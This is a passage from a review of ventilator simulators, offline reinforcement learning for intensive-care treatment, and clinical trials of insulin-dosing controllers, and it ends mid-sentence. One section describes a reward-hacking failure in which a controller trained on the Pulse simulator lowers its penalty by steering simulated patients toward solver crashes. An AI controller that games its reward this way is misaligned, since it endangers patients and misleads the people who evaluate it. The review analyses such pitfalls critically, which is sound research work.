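A run can have several flags, and 663 runs (51.8%) had none. The number of runs without flags ranged from 42 of 160 for the healthy female body to 144 of 160 for the male body with moderate ARDS. No run was flagged as clamped because the team kept every input within the ranges Pulse accepts. Those ranges are narrow for intensive care, since Pulse rejects a starting systolic pressure outside 90 to 120 mmHg.

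Three inputs typically accounted for about 93% of the total influence on an output. However, the method uses only pairs of unflagged runs. In healthy lungs, every pair that changed the oxygen fraction included a flagged run, so the map is blank for that setting, which affects oxygen most.

### Twenty crashes, all on the male body

All 20 solver failures occurred on the male body. They came from eight combinations of inputs, mostly with a low heart rate, low blood pressure and fast breathing. The team had requested pure oxygen in 13 of the runs, but the oxygen setting cannot have caused the failures, because Pulse failed while stabilising the patient, before it applied the ventilator settings.

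Pulse calculates blood volume from weight alone, giving the 67.3 kg male body 4,803 mL and the 56.2 kg female body 3,996 mL. When the researchers lowered the male volume to 4,400 mL and reran the 20 cases, none crashed. The crashes therefore came from a numerical weakness related to blood volume and are not evidence about men's physiology. Eight of the 20 reruns still had another flag.

A second unstable region lies inside the ARDS severity scale. The team set all seven inputs to the middle of their ranges and varied only severity. Pulse crashed for 14 of 100 severities on the male body and 19 of 100 on the female body, all between 0.879 and 0.946. It ran normally above that band, so a user who tested only moderate and extreme cases would miss the crashes.

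### Breaths that would not settle

Tidal volume was the most common problem and the main reason for a flag in 20.6% of runs. The ventilator mode should deliver the same volume with every breath, whether the machine or the patient starts it, but in the flagged runs the volume kept changing. In one run, several breaths near 640 mL were interrupted by ones that were far too small or too large. The problem occurred most often with healthy lungs.

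The simulated patient's own breathing effort was triggering some of the breaths. The researchers reran 64 affected cases, letting this effort trigger a breath only if it lowered airway pressure by a fixed 2 cmH2O. The typical variation in volume dropped from 35% to 1.6%, and 78.1% of the reruns became steady. Nanini and colleagues recommend this fix for generating data but not for treating patients, because a weak patient may be unable to reach a fixed threshold.

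The oscillation resembles patient-ventilator asynchrony, which was missing from the artificial lung that Google and Princeton used. Removing the oscillation makes the data cleaner but also makes the simulated patients more passive.

### Oxygen after two minutes and after five

Two minutes of recording was too short for cases on pure oxygen. In a typical run, arterial oxygen started at about 530 mmHg and was still rising when the recording ended. The team reran 44 healthy cases for five minutes, and arterial oxygen stabilized in 40 of them, at a median of 643 mmHg. That is about 20 mmHg below the value a standard equation predicts for the air sacs.

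Longer runs also revealed a new failure. In six of the 44, arterial oxygen rose above 700 mmHg, and in four of those it reached about 1,400, almost twice the total atmospheric pressure at sea level. Three of the six passed the check for a stable value, so a program that checked only for stability would have accepted them. Five of the six used the female body, which never crashed in the main set of runs.

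The recording time can even change the diagnosed severity of ARDS. Doctors grade ARDS by dividing arterial oxygen pressure by the fraction of oxygen in the inhaled gas, and a ratio of 100 mmHg or less counts as severe. In one simulated patient with unchanged settings, the ratio was 87 mmHg in the second minute of recording and 113 mmHg in the fifth.

### Neither the clean nor the flagged runs are typical

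Deleting the flagged runs would leave a distorted sample for training. Patients with moderate ARDS make up a quarter of all runs but 40% of the clean ones. Healthy patients make up only 14% of the clean runs, all at one of the two lower oxygen settings, 21% or 47%. No clean run has the tidal-volume oscillation. A looser filter that removes only crashes and implausible values keeps 1,134 runs, but 100 of the 146 runs it removes are of patients with severe ARDS.

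Some of the flagged runs are fine. Seventy-six were flagged "not steady" only because blood oxygen saturation was 100%, which is normal for a healthy person on extra oxygen. Of the 34 runs above the 600 mmHg limit for arterial oxygen, 32 would pass with a limit of 700. The Morris design also samples the extremes of each range much more often than they would occur in a hospital. For these reasons, the 51.8% figure does not estimate how often a Pulse simulation can be trusted. When the team drew a new sample for one group of 160 runs, crashes rose from four to seven.

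The results apply to Pulse 4.3.1 and to two lean 18-year-olds. Kitware released version 4.4.0 on 30 September 2026 with revised lung equations, so the unstable regions may have moved.

### What each test can find

A wrong value that is steady and plausible triggers none of the four flags. Only a comparison with patients can detect it, which is how Cornish and colleagues found the errors in sodium and chloride. Of their 85 rejections, 80 concern outputs that the atlas did not track. The two studies share four outputs, and the only rejections among those were three for arterial carbon dioxide.

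Comparing Pulse with patient records works only for treatments that enough patients received. When nobody received a treatment, the bounds cover the whole range of possible values and cannot refute any prediction. Running the simulator can still reveal a crash or an impossible value there, without patient data. It makes sense to do these runs first, since a setting at which Pulse crashes needs no clinical comparison.

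A ventilator controller depends most on how the patient responds to a change of ventilator settings, and neither study compared Pulse's response to such a change with a patient's. Nanini and colleagues suggest running Pulse from patients' recorded states and ventilator settings and comparing the result with the next recorded state. That test would be subject to the same confounding as any other use of records, so it would need bounds like those of Cornish and colleagues.

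### Training a controller where the simulator fails

The simplest danger is that a program can score better when the simulator crashes. Suppose the program loses one point for every half hour that a simulated patient spends in poor condition, over 48 hours. If the patient stays ill throughout, it loses 96 points. If the simulator crashes after five hours and the episode ends, it loses only 10. Unless engineers penalise crashes, the program will learn to steer patients towards them. If they delete crashed episodes instead, the program learns nothing about those patients, who in Pulse include many at the severe end of the ARDS scale.

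Wrong values are harder to notice when the simulation doesn't crash. A model trained on two-minute runs will underestimate how much pure oxygen raises a healthy patient's blood oxygen. A model trained on a mix of male and female runs from the unstable regions can also learn a difference between the sexes that comes only from the solver.

Ward and colleagues trained their network on Pulse runs with randomly chosen ventilator settings, including oxygen fractions from 0 to 1 and breathing rates from 1 to 30 a minute. The atlas covers oxygen fractions from 0.21 and rates from 8 to 20, so fewer than a third of those random settings fall within its range. Their program also sets inspiratory pressure, whereas the atlas tested only a mode that sets volume. This difference is a reason for caution because, in Pulse's own validation tables, Pulse's tidal volume differed from that of a physical test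 lung by 11% to 25% in a pressure-controlled mode, but by at most 2.25% in the volume-controlled mode.

A learned copy of Pulse can hide these failures. Pulse stops with an error when its solver fails, but a neural network trained on the successful runs returns a smooth, ordinary-looking prediction for the same patient. A controller that plans with the network therefore gets no warning when it enters a region where Pulse fails.

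## Treatment policies learned from intensive-care records

Researchers can also learn a treatment policy directly from hospital records, without a simulator. In offline reinforcement learning, a program uses records of what clinicians did and how each patient fared to find a policy that should have done better, without trying anything on a patient. Several groups have done this for ventilator settings and report large gains over clinicians. But they estimated those gains from records of patients whom the new policy never treated, and such estimates become unreliable when the policy differs greatly from ordinary care.

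### Learning from treatment that clinicians chose

The researchers cut each hospital stay into steps, often of four hours, and list the patient's state, the treatment and the next state for each step. They also define a reward, such as +100 if the patient survives and −100 if not. The program then learns a Q-value for each pair of state and treatment, meaning the total reward to expect from giving that treatment now and the best available treatments afterwards. In Q-learning, a common method, the program repeatedly moves each Q-value towards a target:

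target = reward in this step + γ × highest Q-value in the next state

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Over many passes, the outcome at the end of a stay comes to affect the Q-values of the first decisions. The finished policy is to give the treatment with the highest Q-value.

In *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm*, Peine, Hallawa and colleagues (2021) applied this to ventilators with a program called VentAI. They trained it on 11,943 episodes of ventilation in MIMIC-III, the Boston database that Cornish and colleagues used to test Pulse. Every four hours for up to three days, VentAI picks a tidal volume, an oxygen fraction and a PEEP, each from seven ranges, for 343 possible combinations. It recommended tidal volumes of 5 to 7.5 mL per kilogram of ideal body weight, in line with current guidelines, three times as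 often as the clinicians did.

On a scale from −100 to +100, Peine and colleagues estimated a score of 83.3 for VentAI and 51.1 for the clinicians. Without discounting, a score of 83.3 would correspond to about 8% of patients dying, whereas 15.8% of these patients died within 90 days. Halving deaths would be an extraordinary effect for a change of ventilator settings, and the trial of INTELLiVENT-ASV found no reduction in deaths. The clinicians' 51.1 is also an estimate from a learned model. On the test data, VentAI led the clinicians' estimated score by 40.9 points but their observed results by only 20.9. Peine and colleagues caution against converting the score into an exact death rate, and they expect a smaller gain on newer records because low tidal volumes have since become more common.

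Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used the same database and three settings as VentAI, but replaced its table of patient states with a neural network. On a scale from −1 to +1, they estimated a value of 0.743 for their DeepVent policy and 0.502 for clinicians.

In *IntelliLung*, Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025) combined three public databases from the United States and Europe, covering 12,572 patients and about 1.25 million hours of ventilation. Their policies choose six settings every hour. They argue that survival is a poor measure of ventilator settings because so much else affects it, so they reward ventilator-free days and time in safe ranges instead. Their three policies scored −6.90, −5.42 and −3.02, against −8.83 for the clinicians.

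### Reweighting old records to judge a new policy

Estimating how a new policy would perform from records of treatment under another is off-policy evaluation. Peine and colleagues used a form of importance weighting, which counts each old record more or less heavily according to how well it matches the new policy:

estimated value = (1/N) × sum over the N patients of (weight × outcome)

weight = product over all steps of (probability that the new policy gives the recorded treatment ÷ probability that clinicians gave it)

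If clinicians choose a certain setting for a quarter of patients in some state and the new policy would always choose it, each patient who received it counts four times, once for themselves and three times for similar patients who received something else. If the new policy would never have given the treatment recorded at some step, that step has a weight of zero, which removes the whole stay from the estimate.

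One method estimates how patients would fare under a new policy by giving more weight to records in which clinicians made the choices the policy would have made. It gives the right answer if there are enough records and they include every reason for the clinicians' choices. But the number of usable records shrinks with every step. If the policy agrees with clinicians half the time at each of ten steps, only 1 record in 1,024 matches it throughout, or about 10 of 10,000. The estimate then rests on 10 patients who count about a thousand times each, so one more death among them lowers the estimated survival by ten percentage points. Over the 18 four-hour steps in three days, the same rate of agreement would leave fewer than one record in 10,000.

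In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) learned a policy for giving fluids and vasopressors in sepsis and tested it on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 had received treatment that matched the policy closely enough to have a weight above zero. Their stays were also shorter, at 3.7 steps compared with 13 for the whole group. Even a policy that always gave the clinicians' most common treatment matched only 167 patients.

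A common variant, weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N. This keeps the estimate within the range of possible outcomes, but the estimate still depends on the same few patients. In a test of this kind by Gottesman and colleagues, the policy that looked best was never to treat anyone. The only patients who received no fluids or vasopressors throughout their stay were at low risk to begin with, so their good outcomes raised the policy's estimated value.

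Gottesman and colleagues criticised a popular graph that plots deaths against the gap between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommended. Deaths are usually lowest where the gap is zero, but this does not show that the policy works. They got the same U-shaped curve from a policy that chose doses at random and from one that never treated anyone, because sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often.

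### Replies to the critics, and new problems

Gottesman and colleagues recommended policies that stay close to what clinicians do and offer several acceptable treatments instead of one, because more hospital records then match the policy. They did not conclude that researchers should abandon such records. *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions* (Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that some of the same researchers later built to check estimates. It finds the records whose removal would change an estimate most and shows them to clinicians, who can judge whether they are sound. This helps to catch data errors, but clinicians cannot see a reason for treatment that nobody wrote down.

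Kondrup and colleagues, like Yousuf and colleagues, instead used fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a network on the records to predict the total reward under a fixed policy. The training target is the same as in Q-learning, except that it uses the action the policy would choose in the next state instead of the best action. The method learns from every recorded step, so it does not need whole stays that match the policy. Kondrup and colleagues chose it because an earlier comparison in healthcare had found it the most accurate.

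Fitted Q-evaluation's estimates are still guesses for treatments that clinicians rarely gave, and the DeepVent results suggest that it can also overestimate a policy's value. Kondrup and colleagues trained a network only to imitate the clinicians, and its estimated value was 0.572, against 0.502 for the clinicians. They calculated the clinicians' value from real outcomes and the network's by fitted Q-evaluation, so some of the network's lead, and some of DeepVent's, may come from the difference in method.

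Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, found a problem in the reward. The study used Korean registry data on 44,894 stroke patients to learn which clot-preventing drugs to give. Although each stay had only two decisions, importance weighting left an effective sample of 0.21%, or roughly 94 patients, partly because doctors rarely chose some of the drugs. Rhee therefore used fitted Q-evaluation, which showed a small gain over doctors that appeared statistically reliable (+0.0101, p = 0.0002).

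The reward included each patient's disability three months later, which depends heavily on how severe the stroke was at the start. Rhee predicted the disability from information available before treatment and rewarded only the difference between the real and predicted outcomes. After the same correction to a second part of the reward, the gain fell by 75% to +0.0025 and was no longer statistically significant. Such a correction can also remove part of a real treatment effect, but Rhee estimates that it removes no more than 27%. In an earlier check for unrecorded causes, the original gain had appeared very robust because the check did not examine the reward.

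Rhee proposes six checks, including fitted Q-evaluation, a test of how well the records cover the new policy's choices, and a comparison with a simpler causal method. The checklist comes from one registry, and nobody has yet tested it elsewhere.

Comparing policies on a shared benchmark does not avoid the problem of rare treatments either. ICU-Sepsis is a simulated patient built from MIMIC-III, with 713 states and 25 treatments. For 15,587 of the 17,825 pairs of state and treatment, the records contain too few cases to estimate what happens next, so the benchmark's default rule gives a rare treatment the average effect of the common ones. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) compares this with the benchmark's other rule, under which every rare treatment leads to death.

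| Policy | Survival if rare treatments act like common ones | Survival if rare treatments are fatal |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 78.2% | 41.6% |
| Treatments chosen at random | 78.0% | 0.8% |

Under the default rule, choosing treatments at random looks as good as intensive-care medicine. Alif and colleagues propose that benchmarks report a range for each policy, similar to the bounds that Cornish and colleagues applied to Pulse. The fatal rule always gives a valid lower end, but the default rule gives a valid upper end only if rare treatments are no better than common ones. Without that assumption, the ranges showed which policy was better in only 6.6% of the comparisons in which at least one policy used rare treatments.

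### How a search finds the model's mistakes

Sparse data do more harm when a program searches for the best treatment. Suppose 80% of patients in some state survive whatever the ventilator setting. A setting with 1,000 recorded patients will usually show a survival rate within two points of 80%. A setting with ten patients will show 90% or 100% more than a third of the time, by luck. If 20 settings are that rare, at least one will almost certainly look that good, and a program that picks the highest estimate will choose a setting like this. Q-learning then makes the error worse, because it uses the highest Q-value in one state to compute the targets for the states before it.

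Kondrup and colleagues saw this in a version of their program without safeguards. Its average estimated value was above 1, the highest reward any patient could earn. It also recommended many tidal volumes above 15 mL/kg, which clinicians rarely use and which earlier research links to lung injury and death.

The usual remedy is to penalise uncertain estimates. In the example, the standard error is about 1.3 points for the common setting, used on 1,000 patients, and 9.5 for the rare one, used on ten patients, of whom nine survived. If the program subtracts twice the standard error from each estimate, the common setting scores 77.5 and the rare one 71, so the program chooses the common one.

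Researchers have several ways to do this for neural networks:

- Conservative Q-learning, the method behind DeepVent, lowers the Q-values of all treatments during training and raises those of the treatments in the records. A treatment that never appears gets only the reduction.
- An ensemble trains several networks on the same records and lowers a treatment's value where they disagree.
- A density penalty lowers the value of treatments that are unlike the recorded ones. *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (2025) uses one in a policy for taking patients off heart pumps.
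- The program can also leave unfamiliar choices off the menu. Yousuf and colleagues found that only 1,870 of 26,880 possible combinations of settings occurred in their data, and removed the rest for the policy that chooses among fixed combinations.

*Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification in Mechanical Ventilation Treatment* (Eghbali, Alhanai and Ghassemi, 2024) and *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning* also estimate uncertainty, so that a ventilator policy becomes more cautious in unfamiliar situations.

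Yousuf and colleagues measured how far each of their policies differed from the records by training a separate network to score how typical a setting was for a given patient.

| Policy | Estimated value | How typical its settings were |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | −8.83 | – |
| HybridIQL (learns without evaluating treatments outside the records) | −6.90 | −0.38 |
| FactoredCQL (conservative Q-learning) | −5.42 | −28.53 |
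| HybridEDAC (ensemble) | −3.02 | −38.13 |

The better a policy looked, the less its settings resembled those in the data. All three policies had some protection against unfamiliar treatments, so penalties reduce this problem but don't remove it. Yousuf and colleagues acknowledge that fitted Q-evaluation can overestimate values far from the data, and they consider HybridIQL the policy clinicians are most likely to adopt.

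Their measure also showed that a learned policy often gave the same tidal volumes as clinicians but to different patients or alongside different settings. A simpler check would miss this, because the overall distributions of tidal volumes chosen by the policy and by clinicians looked similar when plotted.

A penalty for unfamiliar treatments does not correct the estimated values of familiar ones. If sicker patients often receive a drug and often die, the records contain plenty of examples, so the uncertainty is low and the drug still looks harmful. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, found that learned policies were biased against aggressive treatment for this reason. They developed a correction and flagged options that are rare in the training data. Penalties can also make a policy too cautious, because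 it will avoid a better treatment that clinicians have seldom tried. ICU-Sepsis cannot measure that loss because, under either of its rules for rare treatments, the best policy that avoids them does as well as the best policy overall.

### EHR-MPC: a language model as the patient

In *EHR-MPC*, Pickard, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the patient, which they call a digital twin, and used it to search for a treatment at each decision instead of learning a fixed policy. The model works like the language models behind chatbots, but it predicts events in a medical record instead of words. The researchers turned the records of 36,930 intensive-care patients at eight hospitals in the Boston-based Mass General Brigham system into 469 million tokens. A token can stand for a range of heart rates, a laboratory result, a dose of a drug or the passing of four hours. The model takes up to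 512 tokens as input and predicts the next one, repeating this until it has generated the next 24 hours of the record.

To choose a treatment for sepsis, the program compares four options: a vasopressor, an antibiotic, a steroid or none of these. For each drug, it inserts the drug's token into the patient's record and lets the model continue the record. A second network reads each continuation and predicts either the risk of death or the change in organ failure, and the program recommends the option with the best prediction. This is model predictive control, with a model of records in place of physiological equations. Doctors can change the goal without retraining the model of the patient, whereas a Q-learning policy would need new training.

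Pickard and colleagues first tested the model's forecasts. Its ten most likely predictions included 86.2% of the distinct events among the next five in a real record. Its top prediction was right for 54.8% of medications but only 27.2% of laboratory results, vital signs and orders. The model was therefore better at predicting which drug staff would give next than at predicting the patient's measurements, which a treatment planner depends on.

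They then tested the response to dose. For patients with serious organ failure, they inserted between 1 and 20 tokens of a drug and recorded the predicted risk of death.

| Drug tokens | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steroids | 38% | 33% | 41% | 37% | 22% | 12% |
| Vasopressors | 49% | 56% | 58% | 73% | 62% | 52% |
| Antibiotics | 44% | 50% | 44% | 41% | 47% | 50% |

Pickard and colleagues describe the steroid response as a consistent, monotonic decrease, but the risk rises from 33% to 41% between two and four tokens. Most of the decrease comes above ten tokens in a day, far beyond ordinary practice, where the model has little data to learn from.

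These tests cannot show what a drug does to a patient. As with insulin, confounding lets a model forecast well while being wrong about the treatment's effect. The dose test shows that the prediction changes when the drug tokens change, but there is no measured response to compare it with. The rise for vasopressors could reflect real harm, or it could occur because doctors give them to patients whose blood pressure is collapsing. The fall for steroids could be a real benefit, or it could occur because only patients who survive long enough receive many doses. Pickard and colleagues acknowledge that treatment choices confound their data.

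A stronger test is possible for steroids, because researchers have run more than 60 randomised trials of them in sepsis. The team could simulate one trial's patients with and without steroids and compare the difference in deaths with the difference the trial found. So far they have noted only that their planner recommends more steroids than doctors gave, which agrees with the direction of the trial evidence.

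They also used importance weighting to estimate how well the planner's choices would work. The planner and a Q-learning policy scored about the same, and both scored higher than clinicians. The team capped the weight ratio at 10 for each step, which keeps a few patients from dominating the estimate but biases it. In simulation the planner did better than Q-learning, but the simulated patients came from the same model that the planner searches.

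To address this, the team planned with a version of the model from 40% of the way through training and scored the results with a later version. The planner still did better than clinicians, and the team concluded that its advantage did not come merely from using the same model for planning and scoring. That conclusion is too strong because both versions learned from the same records. If those records make steroids look better than they are, both versions will probably overestimate the drugs' benefit. The test mainly shows that the planner still works with a less accurate copy of the same model. The planner also has no penalty for uncertainty, and it generates only the most likely future for each option, so it cannot distinguish a well-supported prediction from a guess. The short list of options limits the damage because the planner cannot search hundreds of rare combinations.

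### Moving a policy to another hospital

A policy can fail in a new hospital even if patients' bodies respond in the same way, because the same record can mean something different there. If one hospital measures blood gases on a schedule and another only when a patient worsens, a missing value is a good sign in the second hospital but uninformative in the first. Zhao (2026), in the review *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, gives differences in documentation and staffing as reasons why a treatment policy may not transfer. Zhao also notes that a model that forecast well under the new hospital's old treatments can become unreliable when the policy changes those treatments (policy shift).

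VentAI provides the most direct evidence. Peine and colleagues applied the policy from Boston to eICU, a database from 208 US hospitals with 25,086 episodes of ventilation, and estimated a score of 84.1, close to the 83.3 in Boston. This is encouraging because the patients differed, with an average organ-failure score at admission of 2.3 in eICU and 5.6 in Boston. However, the two scores measure slightly different outcomes. The eICU records omit deaths after discharge, which raised mortality in Boston from 11.1% to 15.8%. The 84.1 is also another off-policy estimate, so it shows that the result holds up on other records, but nobody at those hospitals followed VentAI's advice. Peine and colleagues warn that local hospital policies probably shaped the care in both databases and that the findings may not apply outside the United States.

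Later projects used more hospitals but did not test whether their policies work at new ones. Yousuf and colleagues mixed patients from all three databases before setting aside 20% for testing, so the training and test sets contain patients from the same sources. Zhao warns that such random splits hide differences between institutions, and recommends testing on hospitals and years absent from the training data. Yousuf and colleagues planned a study at hospitals in Germany, Spain and Poland.

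In the EHR-MPC study, clinicians' drug choices varied more between the eight hospitals than either learned policy's did. But the hospitals treat very different patients. Staff gave vasopressors to 70% of the intensive-care patients at the largest hospital and 13% at the smallest. The policies' more consistent recommendations may correct local habits or overlook real differences between patients, and the records alone are not enough to tell which.

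## Trials in people of controllers built on learned models

The gains reported for learned ventilator and sepsis policies are estimates from old records, but a few groups have let a learned or personally fitted model influence the insulin doses that people received. In one trial a neural network set the doses, in another digital twins adjusted the settings of automated pumps, and in a third a policy trained on a learned patient model advised hospital doctors. Average glucose was about as good as before, or better, in all three. None of the trials was large enough to measure the risk of severe hypoglycaemia, which is low blood glucose that requires another person's help.

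### A network that copies a tested controller

Boris Kovatchev's group at the University of Virginia had already tested a model predictive controller, UMPC, in people. UMPC searches through possible insulin schedules at every step, which requires a lot of computation for a pump's small processor. For a trial published in 2024, the group trained a neural network to reproduce UMPC's doses without the search. The training data covered about 4.5 million simulated days of UMPC use, according to *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026). The network needed 1.4 milliseconds per dose, compared with 8.3 milliseconds for UMPC.

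The network learned a policy, not a model of the patient. Because it learned from a program, UMPC, the group could generate an example for any situation they could simulate, and no dose had an unrecorded reason. This avoids the confounding that caused errors in the glucose forecasters. But the network inherits any mistake in UMPC and may depart from UMPC in situations that were rare in the simulated days.

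*Neural-net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)*, the registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, describes a supervised hotel study of 15 adults with type 1 diabetes, all users of Control-IQ. Each spent 18 hours on the network and 18 on UMPC, in random order, with the same meals and activities. The network adjusted insulin delivery automatically, so the safeguards were the supervision and the choice of participants. The trial excluded anyone who was pregnant, had a seizure disorder, or had lost consciousness or had a seizure from low glucose in the past year.

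| | Neural network | UMPC |
|---|---|---|
| Time between 70 and 180 mg/dL | 86.08% | 87.25% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 1.88% | 1.79% |
| Average glucose (mg/dL) | 130.0 | 132.3 |

The most informative result came from shadow execution, in which both programs ran at once on the same live readings but only one controlled the pump. Their doses differed by an average of 0.031 units an hour, which would add up to at most about 0.75 units a day if every difference went the same way. Many adults with type 1 diabetes use 40 units or more a day. The glucose results add little, since programs that give nearly the same doses should produce nearly the same glucose levels.

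The trial is therefore good evidence that the network copies UMPC closely in ordinary conditions, but much weaker evidence that it does so in unusual ones. Participants' glucose was below 70 mg/dL for 1.88% of the 270 hours on the network, about five hours for the whole group, and an average difference of 0.031 units an hour could hide rare large differences. According to the registry entry, the study was also too small to establish formally that the network was no worse than UMPC.

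The group has since built a smaller successor to the network, AIDANET, which takes up 11 kilobytes instead of about 3,500, according to Rodrigues and colleagues. *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025) tested it in six adults, who spent a week on it and a week on their usual system in everyday life. In the researchers' comparison, 99% of its doses differed from the original algorithm's by less than 0.032 units, and the two never differed when glucose was below 70. If the system issues a dose every five minutes, the other 1% is about three doses a day, and the 99% figure doesn't limit how much those can differ. Without announcing meals, participants on AIDANET spent 67.7% of the time in range and an average of 1.6% below 70. The researchers did not statistically compare these results with usual care.

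*Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (University of Virginia, 2024) reports that Kovatchev hopes the network will go on to learn from its wearer's data. Neither trial tested this. Once the network did so, it would no longer be a copy of UMPC, so agreement with UMPC would no longer be evidence of safety. It would also be learning from records confounded by its own doses.

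### Digital twins that retune the pump every two weeks

The same centre has also used patient models to adjust a controller instead of replacing it. Its six-month randomised trial, published in May 2025, involved 72 people with type 1 diabetes who used automated insulin delivery. Each had a digital twin that modelled their habits as well as their glucose and insulin. Every two weeks the system used the twin to optimise the person's pump settings, as Ibrahim and colleagues describe. Participants could also try changes on their twin, such as a different rate of background insulin overnight, before making them on the pump.

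The pump's controller, rather than the digital twin, continued to set insulin doses, within settings that were chosen with the twin's help and that the wearer could explore. Kovatchev calls this co-adaptation, because the person and the algorithm both make treatment decisions and both adjust.

*CDT researchers find the future of diabetes management isn't automation* (University of Virginia, 2026) reports that time in range rose from 72% to 77%, about 70 more minutes a day. HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over two to three months, fell from 6.8% to 6.6%. That is a worthwhile gain for people who already had automated systems, whose results tend to level off. *Digital Twin Technology Enhances Blood Sugar Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Myshko, 2025) reports that the approach was meant to overcome this plateau.

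A change from the start of a trial to its end is weaker evidence than a difference between randomised groups, because people in a study often manage their diabetes more carefully. Even a difference between randomised groups would measure the combined effect of the new settings, what people learned by experimenting, and any extra attention they paid to their treatment.

The trial is also a lenient test of the twins' predictions. If a twin changes the settings in the right direction but misjudges the size of the effect, the system can correct them using the next two weeks of data. A twin could therefore be useful here even if it were too inaccurate to choose a single large dose. The twins are probably weakest at predicting low glucose. In the crossover test by Villa-Tamayo and colleagues, the university's replay method passed for time in range but not for time below range. A twin that underestimates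 lows will favour settings that deliver too much insulin, and two weeks of data may not be enough to reveal the error.

### A policy trained on hospital records, with a doctor confirming each dose

In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (2023), Wang, Liu and colleagues used a patient model learned entirely from data. Their program, RL-DITR, recommends insulin injections for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, whose bodies still make some insulin but respond to it poorly.

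The researchers took the records of 12,981 inpatients from two hospitals in Shanghai and divided each day into seven points around meals and bedtime. They trained a neural network to predict the patient's next state, including glucose, from the current state and the insulin dose. They then trained a second network, the policy, on patients simulated by the first. The policy received a high score for glucose in a good range and the lowest possible score for any reading below 70 mg/dL. Training also penalised doses that differed from the doctors'. The program simulates the next day under several series of doses and recommends the best.

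The patient model's glucose forecasts were off by an average of 38 mg/dL in the internal test and 41 mg/dL in the external one. These forecasts were for the treatment doctors actually gave, so they don't show how well the model predicts the effect of a different dose. The researchers also showed that patients did best when their dose was close to the program's recommendation. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern with a policy that chose doses at random, so it is poor evidence for the program. The penalty for departing from the doctors' doses was probably the more important protection, because it kept the policy close to treatments in the records.

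Wang and colleagues then moved towards patients in stages:

- **On paper, against doctors.** For 40 past patients, a panel of three specialists set reference doses. The program was off by 1.18 units on average, junior doctors by 1.46, intermediate doctors by 1.27 and senior doctors by 0.95.
- **On paper, at another hospital.** Reviewers who did not know which plan was which preferred the program's plan to the treating doctor's in 64.2% of comparisons.
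- **At the bedside.** Specialists reviewed 40 of the program's plans before any of them reached a patient, and considered about 70% acceptable. When they reviewed the plans again at least two weeks later, they were willing to adopt 77.5%.

The trial had 16 patients, no control group and at most five days of treatment. A doctor reviewed the doses twice a day, could reject any of them, and accepted 90.2%. The patients ate standard meals, had no scheduled exercise and kept their other diabetes drugs unchanged. Average daily glucose fell from 200 to 155 mg/dL, and time in range rose from 61.4% on the first day to 85.5% on the last. Time below 70 mg/dL stayed at just over 1%, and no patient had severe hypoglycemia.

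These patients had come to hospital to get their glucose under control, so it would have fallen under any competent care. The researchers had estimated from earlier patients, when planning the trial, that doctors' own adjustments lower average glucose by 45 mg/dL. Under the program, with doctors checking it, average glucose fell by the same amount. The trial shows that the system works on a ward and that doctors will use it, but it cannot show that the program contributed anything to the fall in glucose.

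*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial, this time with a control group. The researchers randomly assigned 149 inpatients at three hospitals to insulin doses chosen by the program or by specialists with more than ten years' experience. Over five days, patients' glucose was in the target range 76.4% of the time with the program and 73.6% with the specialists. The difference was 2.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 8.0). The researchers had decided in advance to count the program as no worse if the interval's lower limit was above −6. Neither group had any episodes of severe low glucose.

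This is the strongest result for any of the three approaches because the trial was randomised and compared the program with specialists, a demanding standard. But doctors reviewed the program's doses on their morning rounds and adopted 752 of 760, so the trial tested the program together with a doctor. If the eight rejected doses were dangerous, the program would have a much worse safety record without a doctor, and the trial cannot show whether this is the case.

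### Other learned parts in randomised trials

Rodrigues and colleagues searched for trials up to 24 July 2026 and found only seven randomised trials of AI-assisted insulin dosing, including those of the two neural-network controllers and the trial by Ying and colleagues. In another of the seven, Jacobs and colleagues compared two closed-loop controllers that adjust insulin for exercise. Both had the same safety layer, an LSTM that forecasts glucose and stops insulin when it predicts low glucose.

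Using a forecaster in this way limits the harm it can do, because it can never order extra insulin. If it misses a low, the person is no worse off than without it, and if it raises a false alarm, glucose rises for a while. Time below 70 mg/dL was low in both groups, at 0.96% and 1.30% over 76 hours. Both groups had the safety layer, so the comparison cannot isolate its effect.

Two further trials tested calculators that recommend a mealtime insulin dose by looking up similar past meals and leave the decision to the user. Neither improved time in range. Users can reject good advice as well as bad, and in one trial they accepted 78.7% of the adaptive calculator's doses, compared with 93.5% of the ordinary calculator's.

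### Why zero events in a small trial means little

An estimate of how often severe lows happen is available from a study of Control-IQ+, the current version of Tandem's controller. FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics (2025) reproduces, reports three severe hypoglycaemias among 179 people in 13 weeks, or 6.6 per 100 person-years. One person-year is one person followed for a year, or two people for six months each. For the neural-network trial, this rate gives

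expected events = 0.066 per year × 15 people × 18 hours ÷ 8,766 hours in a year = 0.002

The hotel trial was therefore almost certain to have no severe lows. Even if the network had made them ten times as common, the expected number would have been only 0.02, with a 98% chance of none.

How long would a trial without any events need to be? If events occur independently at a constant rate, then

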